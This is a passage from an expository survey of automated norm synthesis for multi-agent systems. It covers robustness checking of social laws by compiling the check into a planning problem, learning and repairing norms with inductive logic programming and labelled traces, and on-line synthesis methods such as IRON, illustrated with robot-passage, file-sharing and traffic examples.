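The norms produced by the 2009 version were verbose and specific to one problem. It described the world in plain propositions, so each norm referred to particular robots and places. With ten robots and twenty junctions with four approaches each, a rule that no robot may drive into a junction where another robot is standing would need 10 × 9 × 20 × 4 = 7,200 separate prohibitions. In 2010 a revised method used knowledge about the domain to produce more general norms. With variables in place of names, a single norm can express the whole rule.

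Christelis tested conflict-rooted synthesis on benchmark planning domains against a method based on model checking, which systematically examines a system's possible states. Conflict-rooted synthesis produced shorter and more general norms, used less computing power, and found norms in some systems that were too large for the other method. However, the model-checking method accepted a richer language for describing undesirable states.

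### Laws that let agents plan as if they were alone

In Christelis's approach, the designer has to know which states to avoid. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, instead gave each agent its own goal and asked whether the agents could interfere with each other. Each agent chooses a plan that would work if it were alone. A scheduler then decides which agent takes each action. A law is *robust* if every agent reaches its goal no matter which plans the agents choose or what order the scheduler picks.

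Robustness is a stronger requirement than Shoham and Tennenholtz's usefulness. A useful law gives each agent at least one plan that is sure to work, but the agent may have to consider the others to find it. If the law is robust, an agent can ignore the others when it plans, because every plan that works when it acts alone also works when they act too.

Besides banning actions, a law in this framework can mark a precondition as *wait-for*. If the precondition is false, the agent waits for it to become true instead of trying to act and failing. For example, a driver facing a red light waits for green. The agent must be able to sense the precondition, and some other agent or process must be able to make it true, or the agent could wait forever.

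### Two robots and a narrow passage

Suppose robot A has to get from a west hall to an east hall, and robot B has to go the other way. A passage with a west cell and an east cell joins the halls, and each cell has room for one robot. A longer road also joins them and has room for both robots. To keep the example small, A can only drive east and B can only drive west. Each robot has four actions: enter the passage, move to the next cell, leave the passage, or take the road.

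Without a law, both robots may plan to use the passage. A enters the west cell and B enters the east cell. A then tries to move into the east cell, but the action requires that cell to be clear, so it fails.

Telling the robots to wait for a cell to clear prevents the collision but causes a deadlock. A waits in the west cell for B to move, while B waits in the east cell for A.

Banning B from entering the passage removes both problems. B has to take the road, A can go either way, and neither robot's actions can affect the other.

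Without the road, the same ban would strand B in the east hall. The designer would then need a better waiting rule, such as "wait to enter until both cells are clear". That rule is also robust and lets both robots use the passage, but each robot must be able to see the whole passage before entering.

### Turning the check into a planning problem

Trying every pair of plans in every order would be slow even for small systems. Karpas and colleagues instead translate the search into a new planning problem, in which the goal is to make the agents fail, and give it to a planner. Computer scientists call this kind of translation a *compilation*.

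For *n* agents, the new problem contains *n* + 1 copies of every fact. Each agent has a private copy, which shows the world as if that agent were acting alone. The last copy is shared and shows what happens when all the agents act together. The planner controls all the agents and the scheduler. It must bring every agent to its goal in that agent's private copy while causing a failure or a deadlock in the shared one.

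Ten facts describe the passage example: four possible positions for each robot, and whether each cell is clear. The compiled problem therefore has 30 facts, plus some markers for bookkeeping. With no law in force, one solution is the following:

| Step | Move | A's private copy | B's private copy | Shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A enters | A in west cell | B in east hall | A in west cell, B in east hall |
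| 2 | B enters | A in west cell | B in east cell | A in west cell, B in east cell |
| 3 | A moves on | A in east cell | B in east cell | Failure: B is in the way |
| 4 | A leaves | A in east hall (goal) | B in east cell | No change |
| 5 | B moves on | A in east hall | B in west cell | No change |
| 6 | B leaves | A in east hall | B in west hall (goal) | No change |

Without the private copies, the planner could make the robots crash by having them do things that no sensible plan would include. Steps 4 to 6 show that each robot was following a plan that would have worked on its own, so the solution is a counterexample to the law.

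Karpas and colleagues prove that, as long as each agent can reach its goal alone, the law is robust, meaning no counterexample exists, exactly when the compiled problem has no solution. For instance, once B is forbidden to enter the passage, the planner cannot make the shared copy fail.

A designer can use the counterexamples to repair a law by hand. In an early version of the paper, Karpas and colleagues do this for a four-way intersection where every car is going straight. The first check finds a crash. When they make cars wait for the space ahead to clear, the planner finds a deadlock in the middle of the intersection. When they make each car yield to the car on its right, the planner finds four cars yielding to one another. Finally, they require only cars from the north and south to yield, and forbid any car to enter a blocked intersection. This law passes, and every check takes a fraction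 of a second.

The early version also reports tests on 66 problems from a planning competition. With a five-minute limit, the planner found a counterexample for 63 of them, 57 of those in under ten seconds. None of these problems came with a social law, so the tests measured how quickly a planner can find a flaw. Proving that a law has no flaws can take much longer, because the planner must rule out every possible counterexample.

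### Letting counterexamples guide the search

In *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (2020), Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas automated the repairs. Their program starts with no bans and adds one banned action at a time. At each stage it checks that every agent can still reach its goal alone, then runs the robustness check. It stops when a law passes both checks. It cannot add wait-for conditions.

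With 800 actions there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible laws, so the program needs to discard most of them. A robust law must ban at least one action in every counterexample, just as the river law had to ban an action in every fatal outcome. After a counterexample with 30 actions, the program therefore has at most 30 bans to try next instead of 800, and it loses no solution by ignoring the others.

The program also discards any law under which some agent can't reach its goal. Adding more bans will not help, so the program can skip every stricter law without running a planner.

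In the passage example, the counterexample in the table contains six actions, all in the passage, so the program can ignore the two bans on taking the road. Any one of the remaining six bans gives a robust law, even a ban on B *leaving* the passage, because B then has no reason to enter it.

That last law works only if B pursues its own goal. Karpas and colleagues define a stricter property, *adversarial robustness*, for cases where the other agents may want only to obstruct. A hostile B could lawfully enter the passage and stay there, blocking A, so the ban on leaving is not adversarially robust, but a ban on entering is. The same compilation can check this property by treating all of an agent's opponents as one agent whose goal is already satisfied.

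The most successful version of the program scores actions by how often they appear in counterexamples. Each appearance adds two points if the action came before the failure and one if it came after. The program first tries laws that ban high-scoring actions, so a conflict found in one part of the search helps guide the rest.

Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas tested eight configurations on 91 problems from five domains, including rovers collecting samples, drivers delivering packages and aircraft carrying passengers. Most of the problems came from a competition for cooperating agents, so they had to be adapted, with goals assigned to individual agents at random. The program stopped exploring new laws after 30 minutes, but a final check could run longer. The table shows four of the configurations, with averages over the six problems that all eight solved.

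| How the program chose the next law | Problems solved, of 91 | Average time | Average number of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest bans first (breadth-first) | 11 | 394 s | 3.2 |
| Keep adding bans to the latest law (depth-first) | 16 | 281 s | 24.5 |
| Effort needed to find a counterexample | 9 | 155 s | 6.7 |
| Actions common in counterexamples | 18 | 148 s | 16.2 |

Together, the configurations solved 22 problems. They found a robust law for 18 and proved that no such law exists for the other four. About three-quarters of the problems remained unsolved, even though the program used a compact description instead of listing states.

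The number of candidate laws slowed the program more than the difficulty of finding faults in them. On the 22 solved problems, the program generated 51,965 laws. It rejected 18,406 because some agent could not reach its goal, and ran the robustness check on the remaining 33,559. The planner found a counterexample in all but 83 of those checks.

The results also show a risk of over-regulation. The configuration that solved the most problems used about five times as many bans, on average, as the breadth-first search. In one machine-repair problem it banned 25 actions where three were enough. Preferring to ban actions that come before the failure and affect other agents reduced the average from 16.2 to 9.5, but solved one fewer problem. Robustness, like soundness, does not penalize unnecessary bans.

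Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2021), in *Learning-based Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, tried to reduce the search by learning from small problems. An expert supplies a few small examples from a domain, each with a robust law. A neural network learns from these to predict which actions to ban in larger problems, using a graph of the facts, actions and agents. It can mistakenly ban an action that an agent needs or allow one that causes a conflict. The program therefore uses the prediction only to start and guide the search, and accepts a law only if it passes the robustness check. This method outperformed the 2020 search, and it worked even when the experimenters deliberately added errors to the expert's laws.

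### Time, quantities and richer conditions

The scheduler lets one agent act at a time, and each action is instantaneous. Nir and Karpas (2019), in *Automated Verification of Social Laws for Continuous Time Multi-Robot Systems*, point out that real robots move simultaneously, and that making them take turns would require a central controller, which social laws are meant to make unnecessary.

In their version, actions take time and can overlap. An action can have conditions that must hold when it starts, while it is under way, or when it ends. A robot that takes 20 seconds to cross a passage may need the passage to stay clear throughout, so the planner must also look for cases where another robot gets in the way partway through. Robots can wait before an action but not during one, because pausing would make its duration unpredictable. Nir and Karpas demonstrated the check on real robots and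 on standard planning problems.

Plain STRIPS facts are also awkward for representing quantities such as fuel or cargo. In *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*, Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2023) extended the compilation to numeric variables. A law is still robust exactly when the compiled problem has no solution.

*Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) presents the most general version. It works with any planning language in which actions are instantaneous and a computer can efficiently express the negation of a precondition. This covers both ordinary facts and numbers, but not the overlapping actions of the 2019 work.

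The compilation has two stages. In the first, the planner runs the agents together until an action fails, every unfinished agent is stuck waiting, or all the agents finish. In the second, it completes each agent's plan in that agent's private copy, to confirm that the plan would have worked if that agent had acted alone. The planner has also found a counterexample if every agent finishes its plan but some agent's goal is no longer true, perhaps because another agent undid it.

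Tuisov and colleagues compared the new compilation with the 2017 version, allowing 30 minutes per problem. The times are geometric means over the problems both versions solved.

| Domain | Law in force? | Solved, 2017 version | Time | Solved, 2025 version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Yes | 6 | 5.0 s | 6 | 6.2 s |
| Aircraft (Zenotravel) | Yes | 8 | 268 s | 10 | 273 s |
| Stacking blocks | No | 20 | 3.7 s | 20 | 19.8 s |
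| Drivers (Driverlog) | No | 20 | 3.9 s | 19 | 7.2 s |
| Grid | No | 20 | 6.1 s | 20 | 20.6 s |
| Aircraft (Zenotravel) | No | 20 | 9.5 s | 20 | 15.3 s |

Tuisov and colleagues call the new version slightly slower, which is fair for the problems with a law, but it took more than five times as long on stacking blocks. The aircraft results also show that proofs can be much harder than counterexamples. Checks took over four minutes on average with a law in force, but only seconds without one. On numeric problems, which the 2017 version cannot handle, the new one verified nine laws for aircraft, four for grids and one for sleds carrying supplies.

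These experiments check laws but do not search for them. The aircraft law, for example, assigns each passenger to an aircraft responsible for delivering them. Tuisov and colleagues know of no effective law for the block-stacking problems, and they consider a robust law unworkable for the drivers because a driver without a truck depends on others to return one. But the 2020 search found robust laws for six driver problems, so some versions of that domain allow them. A similar search could test candidate laws with the 2025 compilation, which would let it look for laws in richer settings.

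### Goals, action models and obedience

A proof of robustness applies only to the goals in the planner's input. If A has to return to the west hall after finishing its delivery, the designer needs a new check. Karpas and colleagues suggest extending the method by giving the planner a list of possible goals for each agent and by letting agents enter the system at different places and times. Both extensions require the designer to anticipate those goals or entry conditions. Christelis's method avoids this requirement by preserving routes between states regardless of which agents want to use them, but the designer has to specify which states are undesirable.

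The proof also depends on correct action descriptions. If the passage sometimes jams, or a robot is wider than in the model, the proof does not apply to the real warehouse.

Finally, every agent has to obey the norms. Adversarial robustness protects an agent from others that want to obstruct it, but only if those others stay within the norms. In the passage example, if B ignores its ban and drives in, the original collision is possible again.

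## How can norms be learned from examples of good and bad behaviour?

A planner's proof is reliable only if its description of what each action does is accurate. People who could not write such a description can often tell whether a run of the system went well, so several researchers have tried to compute norms from examples. A designer can write short scenarios and state how the norms should treat them. Alternatively, a program can record what agents do, and someone can label each recording as good or bad.

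### Scenarios written by a designer

Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, treat a set of norms much as a programmer treats software with bugs. The rules as written may not produce the behaviour the designer intends, so the designer writes *use cases* to check them. Each use case consists of a trace of events and the outcome the norms should give, such as "the last download is a violation and the earlier ones are not".

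Corapi and colleagues write the norms in answer set programming (ASP), a language in which the programmer states what a solution must satisfy and a program called a solver finds it. A typical rule is

fly(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)

which means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is a penguin. An *answer set* is a way of making every statement true or false that satisfies all the rules and makes nothing true without a reason.

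In a normative system, the rules describe how events change the facts. For instance, a rule might end an agent's permission to download files after the agent has downloaded one. If the trace is complete, there is exactly one answer set, which shows what permissions each agent had at each step and who committed a violation. The solver can compute it in time proportional to the length of the trace, so testing a use case takes little computation.

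When a test fails, *inductive logic programming* (ILP) looks for a repair. ILP is a kind of machine learning that searches for general rules to explain particular observations. From the facts that *a* and *b* are birds and that both fly, it might learn the rule fly(X) :- bird(X). If a third bird, *c*, is a penguin and doesn't fly, adding the condition "not penguin(X)" repairs the rule.

The designer limits the search with *mode declarations*, which list the kinds of statement that may appear in a new rule's conclusion and in its conditions. A shorter list speeds up the search but may exclude the repair that the designer needs. The program looks for a permitted repair that satisfies every use case with the fewest changes to the existing rules. Deleting a rule, adding a fact, adding a condition and deleting a condition each count as one change.

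### Repairing the rules of a file-sharing system

In the case study, each agent starts with several blocks of a larger file and must get the rest from other agents. After downloading a block, an agent must share one before it downloads again, unless it is a VIP. An agent that breaks this rule commits both a violation and a "misuse", and the misuse ends its power to download.

The draft norms consist of six rules and have three faults. The rule that ends an agent's permission after a download makes no exception for VIPs. The rule that defines a download contains a typing error that requires the downloader and the source to be the same agent, so no real download registers. Finally, no rule defines misuse.

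The designer supplies one use case:

| Step | Event | Should it be a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice downloads block x3 from Bob | No |
| 2 | Charlie downloads x3 from Bob | Not stated |
| 3 | Bob downloads x1 from Alice | No |
| 4 | Charlie downloads x1 from Alice | No, because Charlie is a VIP |
| 5 | Alice downloads x5 from Charlie | No |
| 6 | Alice downloads x4 from Bob | Yes, because Alice has not shared since step 5 |

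The draft fails this test because it finds no violation at step 6. The program proposes two changes. One of them revises the rule about losing permission:

```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    not isVIP(X),
    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).
```

In words, if X is not a VIP and downloads a block B at time I, X loses permission to download any block B2. The new condition, "not isVIP(X)", is what the designer intended.

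The other change is a mistake, because the program deletes the whole faulty condition instead of correcting the typing error. Every agent then counts as downloading every block that anyone holds, at every step. This absurd rule satisfies the use case because the use case ruled out only particular violations at particular steps.

Corapi and colleagues found the problem by listing the violations in the answer set, which included unwanted ones at every step. They then tightened the use case to require that no violations occur before step 6 and that Alice commit misuse at step 6. In the next round, the program kept the VIP exception, corrected the typing error and added a rule that a download violation counts as misuse. This took 23 seconds on a desktop computer.

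The solver that tests the norms also repairs them. Before the search, a program attaches a switch to every condition in the rules that the designer allows to be revised. When a switch is on, the solver ignores that condition. The program also gives each rule a slot for exceptions. The solver then looks for the smallest set of active switches, exceptions and new rules that gives the correct result for every use case, and a last step translates this set back into ordinary rules. In the file-sharing example, the solver filled an exception slot with "X is a VIP", which became the condition "not isVIP(X)".

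Exceptions are a good target for automation because they are easy to overlook. Alcaraz notes that the reasons for setting a norm aside in a given context may be even harder to find than the norm itself.

Corapi and colleagues prove that their learning program finds a solution whenever one exists among the permitted rules. With a complete set of use cases it would eventually learn the intended norms, but they call this an ideal case. A designer who could write down every use case would already have a full specification of the norms. In practice the designer supplies a few use cases, checks what the program proposes, and adds more cases. The search also slows as the number of rules, time steps, errors and mode declarations grows, and Corapi and colleagues had not yet measured which of these matters most.

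### Choosing between repairs

A use case often has several possible repairs. In the file-sharing example, Charlie's download at step 4 would also be lawful if block x3, which Charlie downloaded at step 2, did not count towards the sharing rule. This exemption fits even the tightened use case, because Alice's violation at step 6 depends on the download of x5. If the mode declarations let rules mention particular blocks, the program could propose either exemption, since each adds a single condition.

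The designer has to choose between such proposals, and the formulas may not make clear how the revised norms will behave. Athakravi (2011), in *Learning and discovering norms in the context of multi-agent systems*, automated part of this comparison by finding *relevant literals*, simple statements whose truth or falsity would rule out at least one proposal. In the example, one such statement is "Alice has permission to download immediately after step 1". This is false if only VIPs are exempt but true if x3 is exempt, so the designer only has to decide whether it should be true.

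The method ranks the statements by how many proposals each would eliminate, so the designer can start with the most informative one. Athakravi also found that the existing ILP program was sometimes extremely slow or ran out of memory, and identified a faster encoding. Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues worked on the same problem in *Handling Change in Normative Specifications* (2012).

### Letting agents request the changes

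A designer may not know which rules are causing problems, but the agents encounter those problems directly. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework in which an agent can request a change to the rules. The request states what the agent tried to do, what happened, what it expected to happen and why.

The request goes to a *synthesiser*, an agent that is responsible for some of the ordinary agents and sees only what concerns them. The synthesiser takes from the trace the state in which the agent acted and up to three states on either side. It converts these into examples of what should and should not happen, then uses an ILP program to revise the norms. The other synthesisers vote on whether their own agents could still carry out the action. If a majority approves, an agent called the Oracle checks the proposal against a list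 of forbidden revisions and makes the final decision.

Morris-Martin and colleagues tested this on a simulated building in which eight agents tried to visit two rooms. They planted faults in the norms and ran each experiment eight times.

| Fault | Correct repair | Successful runs, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room gets a penalty | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule records that an agent who arrives is in the room | Add the rule | 5 |
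| The limit on a room's occupancy applies even during meetings | Add an exception for meetings | 8 |
| The first agent gets a penalty, and another rule has a condition that can never be true | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

The five unsuccessful runs failed because the synthesiser had too little information. For instance, it cannot infer what an agent's action did if its records lack the state that followed. In three of these runs, the ILP program never finished and the experimenters had to stop it manually. Giving the synthesisers complete information would avoid such gaps, but it made revision considerably slower.

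The framework still requires some manual work. Morris-Martin and colleagues marked by hand which rules the program could revise, and the Oracle needs a list of unacceptable changes. In the meeting experiment, the Oracle used this list to reject some proposals that abolished the occupancy limit. The vote was a weaker check in these tests because there were only two synthesisers, so each proposal needed approval from just one other.

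The agents were also simpler than those in most open systems. They always obeyed the norms, and whenever they perceived a violation in a room, they assumed that the norms were at fault. This assumption was correct because the experimenters had planted the faults. In a building with sound norms, an agent that made the same assumption would ask for useful norms to be removed, and only the vote and the Oracle could prevent their removal.

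### Norms with a condition and a deadline

A use case states the desired outcome in the same terms as the norms. Because the norms in the file-sharing system are about downloads, its designer can say that Alice's last download should be a violation. An objective such as avoiding collisions has no such direct link to the norms.

For objectives of this kind, Dell'Anna and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on complexity, start from traces labelled good or bad and look for a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates. The norm has three parts, each a combination of facts about a state:

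- a condition, which brings the norm into force
- a state that the norm prohibits or obliges
- a deadline, after which the norm no longer applies

Let *X*_C be the set of states that satisfy the condition, *X*_D the set that satisfy the deadline, and *X*_P or *X*_O the set of prohibited or obliged states. Write ρ[*i*] for the *i*th state in a trace ρ. A trace violates a *prohibition* if there are positions *i* ≤ *j* such that

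ρ[*i*] ∈ *X*_C, ρ[*j*] ∈ *X*_P, and ρ[*k*] ∉ *X*_D whenever *i* < *k* < *j*.

In other words, the norm comes into force and the agent reaches a prohibited state before the deadline. A trace violates an *obligation* if there are positions *i* ≤ *j* such that

ρ[*i*] ∈ *X*_C, ρ[*j*] ∈ *X*_D, and ρ[*k*] ∉ *X*_O whenever *i* ≤ *k* ≤ *j*.

An agent violates an obligation with a deadline if the deadline arrives before the agent has done what it had to do. For instance, entering a station might oblige a passenger to pay before boarding a train. A passenger who enters and leaves without boarding commits no violation, because boarding is the deadline and it never arrives.

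### A speed limit from four journeys

Suppose a road runs past a school, with one sign where the school zone begins and another where it ends. A monitor records when a car passes each sign and whether it is going faster than 50 km/h. Between signs it does not record the car's position. Each state in a trace is then one of four:

- E: the car passes the entry sign slowly
- X: the car passes the exit sign slowly
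- F: the car is going fast and is not at a sign
- S: the car is going slowly and is not at a sign

The school labels a journey bad if a child had to jump out of the way. The table shows four journeys and how three possible prohibitions classify them.

| Journey | Label | Never drive fast | No driving fast after E | No driving fast after E until X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, E, S, X, F | Good | Violated | Violated | Obeyed |
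| F, E, S, X | Good | Violated | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| S, E, F, X | Bad | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| E, S, F, X | Bad | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Only the last norm classifies all four journeys correctly. Its condition is passing the entry sign, its prohibited state is driving fast, and its deadline is passing the exit sign. The other two norms would also protect the children if speed is the cause, but they over-regulate. Without the condition, the norm also forbids driving fast before the zone, and without the deadline, it also forbids driving fast afterwards.

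A norm can classify every example correctly and still not be sensible. One example is the prohibition "after driving fast, a car may not pass the exit sign until it has passed an entry sign". Both bad journeys violate it, because the car drives fast and then leaves the zone. Both good journeys obey it, because in one the car drives fast only after leaving, and in the other it passes the entry sign in between. This norm therefore classifies the four traces as well as the speed limit does. A fifth journey, S, E, F, in which the car speeds into the zone and never reaches the exit, would distinguish the two norms. If this journey is labelled bad, only the speed limit classifies it correctly.

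Some sets of traces have no solution. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a good trace (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃) and a bad trace (*s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃), which differ only in that the bad one repeats its first state. Removing a repeated state can't add a deadline or fulfil an obligation, so the good trace violates every norm that the bad one violates, and using several norms at once doesn't help. If *s*₁ means "stopped in the junction", no norm of this kind can allow a car to stop there for one time step but not for two. A designer who wanted such a norm would have to add a fact to the record, such as how long the car has been standing still.

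### Why finding an exact norm is hard

With four distinct states, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets for each of the three parts of a prohibition, and so 16³ = 4,096 possible prohibitions. A computer can check them all. With ten states there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, and each additional state multiplies the number by eight.

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a correct norm exists is NP-complete, for both prohibitions and obligations. As with social laws, checking a proposed norm is quick, and the proof that finding one is hard uses 3-SAT. The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a set of labelled traces for which finding a correct norm amounts to solving the original problem.

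For prohibitions, the construction uses a state *s*, a state *t*, and two states for each variable *x*ᵢ: *u*ᵢ, which stands for "*x*ᵢ is true", and *v*ᵢ, which stands for "*x*ᵢ is false". A few short traces force *s* to be the condition and *t* to be the prohibited state. The only remaining choice is which of the *u* and *v* states are deadlines, and longer traces restrict it as follows:

- The trace (*s*, *v*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ, *t*) is good, so a deadline must come between *s* and *t*. At least one of *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ is therefore a deadline.
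- The trace (*s*, *v*ᵢ, *t*, *s*, *u*ᵢ, *t*) is bad, so at least one of the two trips from *s* to *t* must have no deadline. At most one of *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ is therefore a deadline.
- Each 3-SAT condition becomes a good trace. For "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true", the trace is (*s*, *u*₁, *v*₂, *u*₃, *t*). At least one of the three states in the middle must be a deadline.

Choosing the deadlines thus means setting each variable to either true or false so that every condition has at least one satisfied alternative.

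The problem remains NP-complete if the designer can use up to *m* norms and every bad trace must violate at least one of them. Minimal revision, the problem of finding a correct norm within a given distance of an existing one, is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard as synthesis, because setting the permitted distance high enough to include every norm turns revision into synthesis.

### Settling for a better norm

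A road authority may not need a perfect norm if it can find a better one quickly. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from an existing prohibition and look for a more accurate version of it. The accuracy of a norm is the share of traces it classifies correctly:

accuracy = (good traces that obey the norm + bad traces that violate it) / all traces

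DDNR first generates candidates by editing the three parts of the norm. For example, a norm might prohibit cars that enter the second kilometre of a motorway from exceeding 70 km/h until they reach the seventh. DDNR can *weaken* this norm, so that it prohibits less, by narrowing the condition, raising the speed or letting the norm expire in more places. It can *strengthen* the norm by doing the reverse. It can also *alter* the norm by combining both kinds of edit, such as extending it to trucks while raising the limit.

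The facts that the program adds come from the traces themselves. To narrow a condition, for instance, it looks at the states that brought the norm into force in traces that went on to violate it, and adds facts that were true there. A cap on the number of combinations keeps the running time polynomial, but the program may miss the best norm as a result. It then scores the candidates and keeps the most accurate one. (DDNR treats deadlines slightly differently from the 2021 paper: there is no violation if the deadline coincides with the condition or with the prohibited state.)

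Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a ten-kilometre motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO. On average, half the vehicles were cars and half were trucks. Three-quarters of the drivers obeyed the norm, while the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could. Each trace recorded a vehicle's type and, for every kilometre, its top speed and its smallest distance from the vehicle ahead. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria.

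The experimenters ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 journeys and a different randomly chosen speed norm. These original norms had an average accuracy of 54%. That is hardly better than having no norm, since treating every journey as good would be correct for about 52.5% of them. Most of the original norms were too lax, and only about 7% of journeys violated them.

| Type of revision | Average accuracy of a random candidate | Average accuracy of the chosen candidate |
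|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

Editing a norm at random did not improve it, so the gain came from scoring the candidates against the data. Weakening helped little because few of the original norms were too strict.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also revised norms using three-quarters of the journeys and tested them on the remaining quarter. Average accuracy rose from 53% to 78%, as it had on the full data. But when they tested the revised norms on new journeys with no norm in force, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%. Drivers behave differently without a speed limit, and the revised norms were partly fitted to the behaviour in the journeys used to revise them.

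With two norms, one for speed and one for distance, the program can revise each separately or choose the pair that works best together. The average simulation had about 769 bad journeys and 733 good ones. When the norms were revised separately, drivers violated at least one of them in 561 of the bad journeys and 92 of the good ones. When the norms were chosen together, drivers did so in 413 bad journeys and 38 good ones. Which method is preferable depends on whether the authority is more concerned about missing harmful behaviour or about penalising harmless behaviour.

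These figures show how well the norms classify past journeys. The experiments did not test whether putting the revised norms into force would reduce emissions or travel times, which would depend on how drivers responded.

### What the examples demand of people

A designer who writes use cases needs few examples. One scenario with six downloads was enough to repair the file-sharing rules. The repaired norms are also certain to satisfy every use case. But the designer has to know how the norms should treat each event, choose the mode declarations, and check the proposals for absurdities such as everyone downloading everything.

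Labelling a trace requires less expertise, because a person or a sensor only has to report whether a journey went well, not why. But DDNR used 1,500 labelled journeys for each revision and does not guarantee that the result will be correct, or even better than the original. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe the two approaches as different trade-offs between how much the designer must know about the causes of violations and how much the method can guarantee.

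Labels can also be hard to assign. A traffic jam is a property of the whole road, so it is unclear which journeys through it were bad. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that the same behaviour could receive different labels on different occasions. If a truck's driving pattern coincides with a jam once in ten journeys, a norm against that pattern would misclassify the other nine, and the program would tend to prefer another norm. They left experiments on such data for future work.

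People also have to decide which norms are in force while the monitor collects data. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it causes a jam, and every driver obeys it. The data then contain only lawful journeys that went badly, so DDNR can only propose stricter norms, although the road needs a higher limit. To discover this, the authority would have to collect data under other limits, or under none.

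This may be acceptable when the result is a slow journey, but it is harder to justify when the result is a collision. A program that learns from labelled traces needs examples of accidents, either from real roads or from a sufficiently realistic simulator, whereas a designer can write a use case about an accident that has never happened.

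## How can norms be synthesised while the agents are running?

On-line synthesis tests each norm while the agents are acting, by recording what happens when they comply with it and when they violate it. By contrast, a road authority that revises a speed limit from labelled journeys must first collect and label those journeys.

*On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes five related methods for synthesising norms while the agents are running: BASE, IRON, SIMON, LION and DESMON. In each, a central program makes the norms and needs no advance information about how the agents behave, so the methods suit open systems.

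### From a collision to a norm

Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, explain IRON with the example of a road junction. Each car sees three positions: to its left, in front of it and to its right. Each position holds some kind of vehicle or nothing, and a car can either go or stop. IRON repeats the following steps for as long as the system runs:

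1. Compare the last two states of the junction and check whether any cars have collided.
2. If so, pick one of the cars involved, look up what it saw and did just before the collision, and prohibit that action for every car that sees the same thing.
3. Send the current norms to all the cars.
4. Score each norm by what happens when cars comply with it or violate it.
5. Keep the norm, merge it with others into a more general one, split it into more specific ones, or drop it.

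Suppose a car with another car on its left, and nothing in front or to its right, drives on and collides. IRON then issues this norm:

⟨{left(car), front(nothing), right(nothing)}, prohibited(Go)⟩

The program monitors the whole junction but writes the norm in terms of what a single car can detect, so that each car can determine when the norm applies to it.

An alternative is to tell the cars only which states to avoid. That would leave them more freedom, as Morales and colleagues acknowledge, but each car would have to work out for itself how to avoid a collision. Two cars that meet might also have to agree on which of them stops, and they may not have time to do so.

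The first version of a norm is a guess. The program assumes that the collision resulted from what the cars did one step earlier, and it may pick a car that was not at fault. It therefore has to keep testing the norm.

### Two scores for each norm

IRON gives each norm two scores between 0 and 1. *Effectiveness* measures how well things turn out when agents comply, and *necessity* measures how badly they turn out when agents don't.

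| | No collision follows | A collision follows |
|---|---|---|
| A car complies | Effectiveness rises | Effectiveness falls |
| A car violates the norm | Necessity falls | Necessity rises |

At each time step *t* in which cars comply with a norm, IRON updates its effectiveness *E* as follows:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − α) × *E*(*t* − 1) + α × *r*(*t*)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest results count. The reward *r* is the weighted share of compliance that ended well:

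*r* = *w*ₛ*S* / (*w*ₛ*S* + *w*ₕ*H*)

Here *S* is the number of times a car complied at this step without a collision, *H* is the number of times a car complied and a collision followed, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₕ are weights.

Take a norm with an effectiveness of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Cars comply with it ten times in one step, eight times successfully and twice with a collision. With equal weights, the reward is 8/10 = 0.8, and the new score is

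0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

If collisions count five times as much, the reward is 8/(8 + 5 × 2) = 8/18, or about 0.44. The new score is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.44 ≈ 0.494

The same ten events now lower the score slightly instead of raising it. Morales and colleagues used this five-to-one weighting in their traffic experiments to penalise a norm heavily if cars could obey it and still crash. The weights matter only in steps where some complying cars crash and others don't. If none of them crash, the reward is 1 whatever the weights are, and if all of them crash, it is 0.

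The formula for necessity has the same form, but the reward is the weighted share of violations that ended in a collision. In the traffic experiments, a harmful violation counted twice as much as a harmless one. Three harmful and three harmless violations in one step would give a reward of 6/9, or about 0.67, instead of the unweighted 0.5.

IRON averages each of a norm's two scores over a recent period, so one bad step is not enough to remove the norm. It then adds and subtracts each score's typical deviation to get a range. It merges the norm with others only if both ranges are entirely above a threshold, and splits or drops it only if either range is entirely below a second, lower threshold.

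### Merging norms and splitting them again

Suppose that collisions at the junction have led to three norms, each of which tells a car to stop in one situation:

| Norm | On the left | In front | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambulance | Car | Nothing |
| 2 | Police car | Car | Nothing |
| 3 | Fire engine | Car | Nothing |
| Merged norm | Emergency vehicle | Car | Nothing |

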